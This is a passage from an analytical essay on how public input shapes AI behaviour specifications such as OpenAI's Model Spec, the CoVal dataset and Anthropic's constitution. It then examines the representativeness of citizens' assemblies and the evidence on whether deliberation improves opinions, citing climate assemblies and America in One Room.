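The adopted change was a clarification, which OpenAI defines as a change that fits the Spec's existing principles but makes the wording clearer. The public had less success when it disagreed with the company about substance. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks rules from "root" rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that the context can override. For example, the model no longer has to avoid swearing if a user asks for a realistic pirate.

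The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that users can change, and the least over rules they cannot override. OpenAI could reply that root rules mostly concern dangers such as weapons, where expertise matters more than preference. That argument is good for rules about weapons, but weaker for a root rule that depends on a value judgement, such as where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation.

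OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is a useful test of the three standards. Under the fidelity standard, the company was wrong to overrule the people it asked if they represented its users. But OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects. Someone who ranks a single campaign message has no reason to think about millions of messages, each designed for its reader. A supporter of tailored content could accept the concern about wider effects as relevant, so OpenAI's reason does fairly well under the justification standard.

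However, participants didn't get a chance to consider that reason. OpenAI could have shown them the concern about mass persuasion and the best reply to it, then asked them to rank the answers again. If most still wanted tailored content, OpenAI could no longer attribute the result to a lack of context. The company concluded that it needed "more deliberation and expert input" before making more consequential changes. It makes the same point about erotica, which participants assessed without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots.

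### Recording criteria as well as choices

The same study also produced the CoVal dataset, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released to show why people prefer some answers to others. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet, such as giving evidence or avoiding moral judgement, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

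The full dataset covers 986 prompts and has about 15 criteria for each, many of which conflict. For example, one prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Two of its criteria, both rated positively on average, are to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high ratings. It leaves out both of these criteria for the polygyny prompt.

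CoVal-core would be easier to train on, but it hides the disagreements a developer most needs to know about. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer who looked only at CoVal-core might not realise that participants disagreed about whether to mention religion.

The full version can be scored in a way that keeps minority views, but the weights are questionable. When an answer meets a criterion, it receives

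points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest score that any answer could achieve. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that no other participant saw, is also worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. One enthusiastic participant can thus count as much as 16 moderately favourable ones. This preserves unusual ideas that the researchers did not think of, but it gives people very unequal weight. The researchers could fix this by showing each new criterion to a random sample of other participants.

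Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study on 140 of the prompts to check whether the scores predict what people like. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. Each person ranked three answers per prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten by a language model to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten by the model only to be clearer and more helpful. The third answer helps separate the effect of the criteria from that of general polishing.

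When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for the participants who wrote the criteria and for new ones. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, matching its order for about 75% of pairs with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core.

The difference between 60% and 75% is partly due to disagreement among participants. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A agrees with the crowd but can be right about only 60% of individuals. The success rate also rose with the gap between two scores, and many of the choices were probably close because all three answers in the second study were versions of a favourite. Still, the scores put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order even for the crowd as a whole, so the criteria explain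 only part of people's preferences.

CoVal comes closer to the justification standard than a set of rankings does, because a critic can read the criteria and object to them. But a criterion isn't necessarily a reason. "Give a factual reply only" explains why someone chose a particular answer without giving others a reason to want the same thing. Some participants did give such reasons. One criterion, for a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, is to present both sides "to allow the user to come to their own analysis and conclusion". A person who wants a straight answer can understand that reason and argue with it. A future study could ask every participant for such a reason, then show it to people who had rated the criterion negatively.

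Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a way to study disagreement and compare models. They caution that a higher score isn't always better, because the criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. So far, CoVal is better understood as a record of public preferences than as the target for an OpenAI product.

### The targets now in use

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI still write the main documents describing how Claude and ChatGPT should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasoning behind them. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not report holding a public vote or convening a panel.

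In December 2025, shortly before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a version of Claude interviewed about 81,000 Claude users to learn what they hoped AI would do and what worried them. Anthropic published the results after the constitution. The interviews could inform later versions of the constitution, but they were about AI in general, and participants did not vote on rules for Claude.

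The number of participants is also weak evidence of fidelity. A random sample of 81,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3 for a sample of 1,000. But the margin of error covers only chance sampling error, and these participants were users of one product who chose to be interviewed. Suppose a tenth of the public uses Claude, and 60% of users and 40% of everyone else support a rule. Support in the whole public is 42%, but a survey of users would show 60%, however many of them took part.

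OpenAI gives the public a more explicit but limited role. It says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, which it gathered through feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text, so the public can supply ideas but has no vote on adopting them. This is in some tension with the October 2025 Spec's commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, unless OpenAI's employees can represent humanity.

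OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is unclear how much the public contributed to this revision.

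The public would probably approve the five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would disagree with them, but that they often conflict. A group-aware vote might approve all five without settling how OpenAI should handle erotica, where respect for adults' choices has to be weighed against possible harm. He also regrets that OpenAI removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, as part of what it called retiring style guidance. OpenAI could have asked the public whether those are matters of style or important values.

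Both companies now rely more on a model's judgement and less on short rules, which changes the kind of public input they can use. Anthropic could turn a popular statement into a line of its old constitution with minor rewording, but a document that explains how to weigh competing values needs input that is more like an argument.

The table compares the public exercises by the three standards.

| Exercise | Fidelity | Deliberation | Justification |
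|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults matched on four traits, not including race; people unfamiliar with AI excluded | None | Support required from both opinion groups, but no reasons collected |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | None | Written explanations, but no replies from people who disagreed |
| CoVal | Same participants, with 297 new people in the follow-up | None | Criteria recorded, only some of them with reasons |
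| Anthropic's user interviews | Claude users who chose to take part | None | Hopes and fears in users' own words, not tested on others |

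## Whether a matched panel shares the public's views

Anthropic matched its voters to the population on only four traits, and a developer could easily add more. But demographic quotas correct for self-selection only if people who accept an invitation think like people of the same age, education and so on who decline it. Much of the evidence on this comes from citizens' assemblies on climate change, because researchers have asked their members and the public the same questions.

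### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

Six committees of the British Parliament commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions. Parliament sent letters to 30,000 addresses, a fifth of them in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. According to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, 1,748 people volunteered. That is 5.8% of the number of letters, and British assemblies typically get between 3% and 7%. But each letter invited everyone in the household aged 16 or over, and Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people, of whom only 2.9% volunteered.

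The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, then selected 110 people, and 108 came to the first weekend. It set quotas for six demographic traits and, unusually, for one attitude, concern about climate change. The figures for the public's level of concern came from a national poll.

| Concern about climate change | Public | Assembly | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 52% | 49% | 53 |
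| Fairly concerned | 33% | 32% | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 15% | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 3% | 3 |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 1 |

The organisers deliberately gave the two less concerned groups about three more seats than their combined share, but had little choice about who filled them. Flanigan and colleagues counted only 4 people who were "not at all concerned" among the 1,715 volunteers, too few to fill the 6.5 seats that a proportional share would have given them. If such people made up 5% of the 60,000 who could have replied, about one in 750 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 people overall. Someone who isn't worried about climate change but will give up several weekends to discuss it may not have much in common with the unconcerned people who didn't volunteer.

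The attitude quota also left other opinions unbalanced. In *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021) found that 18.3% of the members they surveyed felt close to the Green Party, which 1.8% of eligible voters had voted for in the 2019 election. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because people can feel close to a small party but vote for a bigger one or not vote at all, but it is hard to explain a tenfold difference that way. The median member was exactly in the centre of a left-right scale, so an organiser who checked only that scale would have missed the imbalance.

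Attitudes can also change after recruitment. The share of surveyed members who were very or fairly concerned rose from 82% when they signed up to 88% on the first evening, before the main sessions began. Perhaps some had been reading about the subject. Elstub and colleagues recommend telling people as little as possible about the topic when inviting them, which would also make enthusiasts less likely to dominate the replies.

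### People who accept and people who decline

The organisers of France's 2019–2020 climate convention set quotas for six demographic traits but none for attitudes. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) explain in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* that population figures for attitudes are rarely as reliable as a census. Recruiters contacted 96,500 telephone numbers. About 11,400 people responded, 4,100 were interested, and 159 attended the first session.

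Fabre and colleagues compared the members' answers with surveys of the French public. Members were more trusting of other people and somewhat more in favour of climate policies. They cared more about protecting the environment and less about teaching children obedience, and were slightly less in favour of taking from the rich to give to the poor. The largest difference was that 87% of members thought randomly selected citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about 30% of the public. But members answered most of these questions on the convention's first day, after it had started, so meeting one another may already have raised their confidence.

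Fabre and colleagues nevertheless call the convention broadly representative. Members and the public ranked climate policies in a similar order, and each proposal the surveys covered had majority public support, except a lower motorway speed limit. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which rules are popular, but less so for one who trains on the size of a majority or whose question splits the public nearly in half.

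To separate self-selection from the effect of taking part, researchers need to compare members with volunteers who were not selected, as well as with a sample of the population. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) did this for the Good Council, a 50-person Austrian assembly on wealth inequality. Neither the unselected volunteers nor the population sample attended, so any difference between them must come from who volunteered. With a group of unselected volunteers, researchers could also have measured how much of the French members' confidence came from attending.

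Volunteers can also differ in ways that no organiser would think to measure. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a large Austrian field experiment in which participants recruited with a standard letter were unrepresentative in their "locus of control", the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them. That could matter for a chatbot's rules, because people who feel in control of their lives may, for instance, see less need for warnings.

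A panel that starts out balanced may not stay balanced. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that across 25 American and Canadian assemblies, young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. The assemblies therefore lost many of the people quotas are meant to include.

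### How far demographics predict views

If people's traits largely determined their opinions, a demographically balanced panel would have roughly the right opinions too. Statisticians describe the strength of such a link by R², the share of the variation in a view that the traits explain. It is 0 if the traits tell us nothing about the view and 1 if they determine it completely. For a panel drawn at random but balanced perfectly on those traits, the typical chance error is approximately

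error = error of a simple lottery × √(1 − R²)

With an R² of 10%, balancing the panel reduces the error by only 5%. Even an R² of 50% reduces it by just 29%.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested how much balancing a panel with quotas helps it match the public's views. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a miniature population and repeatedly drew panels of 40 from it, using different quotas. They measured each panel's error as the share of its members who would have to change their answer about climate concern for the panel to match all 1,151 respondents.

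| Quotas | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (simple lottery) | 9.4% |
| Seven demographic traits | 9.5% |
| Demographic traits and party | 9.1% |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 3.5% |

The demographic quotas made no difference, as the formula predicts if R² is close to zero. Adding party to the quotas hardly helped either, although party and climate concern were moderately related. Nobody in this experiment could decline to serve, so it measures only chance error. Demographic quotas may help more when, for example, graduates are more likely both to volunteer and to hold a certain view.

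Before Meta's 2023 forum on AI, the German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 questions, even after demographic weighting. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. A developer should therefore not assume that a demographically balanced panel has typical opinions about AI. It can check by asking the panel a few questions from a recent national survey.

Many people might also prefer a panel matched on opinions. Kalayci and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. A shared party or level of climate concern mattered more to respondents than any shared demographic trait. One wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Demographic traits still had some influence, especially age among people under 30.

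### The arithmetic of small panels

Suppose everyone accepted the invitation, so that self-selection disappeared. A small panel could still differ from the public by chance. If a share *p* of its *n* members supports a rule, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 100 members who are evenly split, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. In the earlier example, 58% of a sample didn't want a chatbot to give its own political views. If that sample had 100 members, the share of the public who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%, so the developer couldn't be sure that a majority agreed. Results for subgroups are even less certain. If 20 of the members are over 65, the margin for their views is about 22 points.

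Small groups may also be missing altogether. A group that makes up 2% of the population should have two of the 100 seats, but under a simple lottery the chance that it gets none is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The panel has another 27% chance of including exactly one member of the group. A quota can guarantee two seats if the organisers think of the group in advance, but two people are still too few to show what the whole group thinks.

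### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is an attitude quota, which Elstub and colleagues recommend for citizens' assemblies in general. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a recent British panel whose organisers set quotas for political views and climate concern. In *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), Kyi, Gölz and colleagues propose assemblies that would decide how companies may use personal data, including to train generative AI models. They suggest balancing members' attitudes to privacy, but warn that attitudes are harder to measure than demographics. Organisers also have to trust volunteers to report their attitudes honestly.

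Attitude quotas are more useful for broad outlooks, such as whether AI worries or excites people, than for the specific question the panel will discuss. To set a quota for views on undisclosed chatbot memory, the organisers would need a reliable survey of the public's views on it, and under the fidelity standard they could then use that survey instead of the panel.

A second option is to oversample some groups, giving them more seats than their share of the population. This protects small groups against absences and lets more of their members speak. It may also increase trust. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected have a bigger say* reports that, in a survey of about 3,000 people in the UK, respondents had more confidence in assemblies that reserved extra places for the people most affected. However, oversampling breaks the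 principle of equal weight. Organisers can correct for this when they count votes, but not during discussion, where an extra member may persuade others.

Weighting works in the opposite direction, by making each member of an under-represented group count for more. Suppose a group is 10% of the population but has only 2 of 100 seats. Each of its two members then gets a weight of 5, and everyone else gets about 0.92. The usual measure of how much information is left is

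effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is about 75, so the margin of error rises from 9.8 to 11.3 points. Two people's answers also now make up a tenth of the result.

Flanigan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the lottery. They use demographic traits to estimate each volunteer's probability *q* of accepting an invitation, then make the chance of selection roughly proportional to 1/*q*. In the Climate Assembly UK pool, the lowest estimate was 0.78%, so that volunteer would get almost four times the chance of someone with the average probability of 2.9%. This evens out people's chances only as far as the traits in the model explain who volunteers, so it doesn't correct for people replying because they are interested in the climate.

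A larger panel reduces chance error but not self-selection, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Sending more invitations can help by giving organisers more volunteers to choose from. At the rate seen in Climate Assembly UK, organisers would have needed to send nearly 490,000 letters to find 65 people who were not at all concerned about climate change, ten for each of the group's 6.5 seats.

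Persuading more people to accept would address the cause of the problem. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 per weekend and covered childcare. In *Participation in the Good Council*, Haselmayer (2025) found that money was a particularly important motive in Austria for unemployed people and for those less interested in politics, who are often missing from such events.

### Which population to match

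All these methods assume the organisers know which population they want to match. For a national climate policy, that population is fairly obvious, but a chatbot may have users in almost every country. Davies (2024), in *TechSalon New York*, points out that a few countries develop the most advanced AI, while its effects are global. A 100-seat panel that matched the world would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States.

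Whether each person or each country counts equally can decide the result. In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, 65% of Brazilians but only 32% of Germans ended up in favour of personalisation based on online activity. Support across the two countries is about 56% if every person counts equally, because Brazil has many more people, but 48.5% if each country does.

A company might prefer to match the panel to its own users, since they have to live with the chatbot's behavior. That is reasonable for defaults such as tone or swearing, which mainly affect the person in the conversation. It is harder to defend for rules about political persuasion, because people who have never used a chatbot are still governed by the politicians its users help elect. The panel should therefore match the population that the rule affects. Where the effects stay within one country, a developer could also consult separate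 national panels and train the model to follow different rules in different countries.

### When containing every view is enough

Defenders of mini-publics can reply that a panel is meant to exchange arguments, not to serve as a small opinion poll, and one person is enough to make an argument. On this view, a panel should contain all the main perspectives, but it hardly matters whether a perspective has five seats or fifteen.

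This aim is much easier to achieve, at least without self-selection. If 5% of the public hold a view, a simple lottery for 110 seats has a less than 1% chance of selecting nobody who holds it. But among the 1,715 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, only four were not at all concerned about climate change. A simple lottery among those volunteers would have had about a 77% chance of excluding all four. So even organisers with this modest aim may need an attitude quota.

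Whether the defence works for an alignment target depends on what the developer wants from the panel. If the developer wants a list of considerations, or a rule whose reasons all sides can accept, the exact share of panel members holding each view matters little, because one well-argued objection can show that a rule needs changing. To test whether the panel was broad enough, the developer could convene a second one and see whether it raises important new arguments.

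The share of panel members holding each view matters when votes are counted, because preference training under the Borda or Copeland rule can produce a different model if a few members switch sides. Anthropic's group-aware consensus seems less sensitive to these shares because its formula ignores the size of each opinion group. But it still requires a good estimate of the agreement rate within each group, and in a group with two members that rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

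## Whether deliberation improves opinions or only changes them

A panel that matches the public's opinions before a weekend of deliberation may no longer match them afterward. Under the deliberation standard, that change is the purpose of deliberating. But people also change their minds because of a slanted briefing, a forceful speaker or a wish to fit in. A developer who trains a model on the panel's later answers therefore needs evidence that they are better than the earlier ones.

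### What would count as improvement

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define improvement without assuming that any policy is right. Deliberation improves an opinion if it moves a person closer to their "full-consideration" attitude, the view they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. People with different values can have different full-consideration attitudes on the same question. Nobody can observe these attitudes, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs.

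Knowledge is the easiest sign that opinions have improved to check, because a questionnaire can include factual questions. But a person can learn true facts that all favour the same side. Another sign is consistency. For example, the Deliberative Reason Index scores how well people's reasons fit their choices, though a consistent view can still be mistaken.

An improved opinion should also depend less on the question's wording. Suppose 60% of people agree that a chatbot should "keep its political opinions to itself", but only 45% agree that it should "refuse to share its political opinions when asked". The two rules are nearly the same, so most of the 15-point gap comes from the wording. If the gap shrank to 5 points among participants and stayed at 15 in a control group, deliberation would have made people's views less dependent on wording. Deliberative polls cannot detect this because they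 ask everyone the same questions before and after.

A considered view should last longer than a passing mood. But people can also hold a bad opinion for decades, so durability alone is weak evidence that deliberation improved their views. It is stronger evidence when the same people have also learned something and can explain why they changed their minds.

### America in One Room

The best-known controlled test took place in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from across the US for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three completed it. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered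 essentially the same questions.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and a majority of each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. The table gives average ratings for four of these proposals.

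| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the result was significant compared with the control group. Those 20 include the trade agreement, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. On the 21 less divisive proposals, however, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

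The gap between the parties can also shrink without both becoming more moderate. On all four proposals in the table, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap changed because one moved further. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees, and they became more opposed. Agreement also doesn't show that either party is right, since both can converge on a mistake.

Fishkin and his colleagues think partisans had formed their views after hearing mostly one side. If so, a balanced discussion should move them towards the other side, and the most extreme might move as much as anyone. People who had chosen 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. They couldn't have moved any other way, but the result held for all 26 when the researchers compared them with similar people in the control group.

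A slanted briefing is harder to rule out. Republicans moved in a liberal direction on all five divisive immigration proposals, even though experts with opposing views had checked the materials. On the economy, though, participants moved to the right. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government-funded savings account for every newborn, fell from 62% to 21%. A general left-wing slant therefore seems unlikely, but the immigration materials could still have made a weaker case for one side.

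*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a partial replication, held online in 2021, in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 groups. Software managed the discussions, as it did in Meta's forum. The paper reports that participants' views changed significantly more than those of a control group of 661 on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions. Republicans generally moved towards stronger climate action, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Participants also became more likely to agree with factual statements about climate change, especially if they had initially opposed climate policies. Those whose factual beliefs changed more tended to change their policy views more, which suggests that learning contributed to the shift.

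### Ten months later

In July 2020, the researchers surveyed the Dallas participants again, and 491 replied. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
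| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and even less of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Most of the change on health care remained, but that change was small. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out".

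Feelings towards the other party followed the same pattern. Over the weekend, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by 14. Ten months later, these ratings had largely returned to where they started. In *Position*, Enríquez and colleagues cite the follow-up as evidence that deliberation has persistent effects on hostility between parties, but the follow-up's results on this point show the opposite.

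The follow-up did find that, in October 2020, more participants intended to vote for Joe Biden (59.5%) than members of the control group (44.6%). Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants were following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. But participants were also better educated than the control group and started about a third of a point further left on the policy score. In an analysis that adjusts for such differences, the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points. Greater engagement is a benefit if the event caused it, but it doesn't show that participants' policy views had improved.

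Fishkin and colleagues argue that it matters little for public consultation if changes of opinion fade. They see the answers given just after deliberation as the public's recommendation, and expect people to drift back towards their earlier views once they forget the arguments and return to their usual news sources. This defence is fair, because someone who studies mortgages, chooses one and then forgets the details has not necessarily chosen badly.

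Opinions may fade after the event because participants forget the arguments, or because the mood of the weekend had swayed them. To tell which, organisers could remind some participants of the arguments on both sides ten months later, without bringing the group back together. If their opinions returned to where they were just after the event, forgetting would be the likelier cause.

### Separating the discussion from the briefing

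A deliberative poll combines reading, expert panels and small-group discussion, so comparing participants with a control group that gets none of these can't show which one changed people's minds. If reading were enough, a developer could send thousands of people a booklet instead of paying for a weekend event.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this with 132 people from the New Haven, Connecticut, area. The participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received briefing materials on both topics in advance. A lottery decided which topic each small group discussed first, and participants answered the questionnaire again before switching topics. By then, everyone had received both briefings but had discussed only one topic.

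The table shows how far opinions had moved by then, on scales from −1 to 1.

| Opinion measured | Had discussed the topic | Had not yet discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for non-mandatory revenue sharing over local control | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Preference for expanding the airport over closing it to passengers | −0.168 | −0.085 |

On revenue sharing, people who had received the briefing but not discussed the topic hardly changed their views. After their own session that afternoon, their views moved by 0.318, almost exactly as far as the first group's had. On the airport, both halves had become less keen on expansion, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Most of that change seems to have happened before the weekend, while participants were reading at home and talking to friends and family.

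This is probably because people already knew about the airport. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and only seven that mentioned revenue sharing. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in policy experiments, notes that other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues. For a chatbot developer, discussion may therefore matter more for unfamiliar questions, such as what a chatbot should remember, than for political arguments people have heard for years.

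The experiment separates the effect of the weekend sessions from that of the preparation, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of discussion from that of information, because each session included a panel of experts as well as small groups. Among people who had discussed revenue sharing, correct answers to two factual questions about it rose from 24% to 64%, compared with a rise from 27% to 34% among those who had only received the briefing. The sessions may have changed opinions mainly by teaching people facts, in which case a good lecture might do the same. To find out, organisers would need to assign some people to hear the experts without joining a small group.

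Farrar and colleagues also measured whether people's rankings became more orderly. Suppose a chatbot can refuse to give a political opinion, give one with the opposing case, or give one alone. These options form a natural line, with the balanced reply in the middle. A ranking fits the line if the person's support falls steadily on either side of their favourite. With three options, this means the middle one is not ranked last. When everyone's ranking fits, the rankings are called single-peaked.

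The measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line:

S = people whose rankings fit the line / all participants

For revenue sharing, this share rose from 52% to 80% over the whole event. Halfway through, it had risen from 47% to 78% among those who had discussed the topic, but only from 56% to 63% among the others. For the airport, it rose only from 77% to 81%.

This matters for the aggregation rule because if all rankings are single-peaked along the same ordering of options, majority preferences can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under the Copeland rule, three options in such a cycle would have one win each, so the developer would have no winner to train on. But that ordering can also come from the organisers. Farrar and her colleagues suggest that participants may adopt an ordering that political elites already use, and a booklet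 that sets out the options from left to right could easily teach them one.

### When discussion makes views more extreme

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has argued that discussion often pushes groups further in the direction they already lean, a tendency he calls the "law of group polarization". In 2005, Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade tested it in Colorado. They put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs in separate small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another afterwards, even in their private answers.

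Two mechanisms could explain why discussion moves a like-minded group further toward the view it started with. In a group that already wants chatbots to avoid politics, members will mostly hear arguments for that rule, including some they hadn't thought of. They may also compare themselves with the others and move further to fit in. Participants could leave feeling better informed, though many would have learned more about only one side of the issue.

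Unequal influence is a separate danger. Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg ran experiments that varied how many women were in a group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. They found a substantial gender gap in speaking and in perceived influence. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, and when a group with many women decided by majority. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women for the whole panel is therefore not enough to prevent the gap, because the small groups can still be unbalanced. If organisers draw ten-person groups at random from an evenly split population, about one in six will have three women or fewer.

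A rule about sexual content could reflect arguments made mostly by men even if half the votes came from women, and a developer who saw only the final votes would miss this.

### A test across 21 polls

Luskin and his colleagues looked for these problems in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave them 2,601 cases, and converted all opinions to a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, a positive average means that the distortion occurred, and a negative average means that opinions moved the opposite way.

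| Possible distortion | What they measured | Average | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Fall in the spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the initial views of its advantaged members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

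The range for domination covers separate tests for men, people with more education, people with higher incomes, and people with all three advantages. All these averages are small, even though individual answers changed by an average of 0.20. If five members of a 20-person group each moved 0.1 towards the middle, the group's average would shift by 0.025, slightly more than the average movement away from the extremes. Luskin and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Alice Siu, which found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in deliberative polls spoke for about the same length of time.

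These results are good evidence that discussion doesn't have to produce the Colorado pattern, but much weaker evidence that it improves opinions. Suppose half the groups start at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and a slanted briefing moves them all up by 0.1. The groups that started at 0.6 have polarised by 0.1 and the others have moderated by 0.1, so average polarisation is zero even though the briefing misled everyone. Fishkin was also testing his own method, so a similar analysis by an independent team would be valuable.

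### Why the designs disagree

The most obvious difference is that the Colorado groups were like-minded by design, whereas deliberative polls assign a varied sample to groups at random. But random assignment can't create disagreement that the panel lacks. If 85% of a panel favour a rule, about one in five randomly assigned groups of ten will contain only supporters. A developer who recruits only enthusiastic users may therefore end up with groups much like those in Colorado.

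The group's task matters too. In Colorado, each group tried to reach a shared decision, which gave members a reason to move towards one another. A deliberative poll removes that pressure, and its moderators discourage people from announcing their final position. The moderators also raise arguments from the briefing that the group has overlooked. A citizens' assembly can use good moderators and balanced materials, but its members still have to agree on recommendations, so the results from the 21 polls don't automatically apply to assemblies.

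Some of these protections seem to work even without mixed groups. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä ran an experiment in Finland in which people discussed immigration, some of them in like-minded groups. The groups had balanced information, trained facilitators and rules for discussion. Participants opposed to immigration became more tolerant on average. This suggests that like-mindedness alone doesn't make groups polarise, though the experiment doesn't show whether the information, the facilitators or the rules made the difference. Luskin and his colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual design features.

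### What a developer should publish

A developer who trains a model on post-deliberation views should publish enough for outsiders to check whether the event distorted them:

- **A control group.** The developer should report its answers to every question, before and after. Ideally, a lottery would divide people who have already agreed to attend into participants and paid controls, which would avoid the initial differences found in America in One Room.
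- **A group that gets only the briefing.** This would show what the discussions and expert panels added. *Does talking matter?* describes a study that used comparison groups for this purpose in a citizens' assembly.
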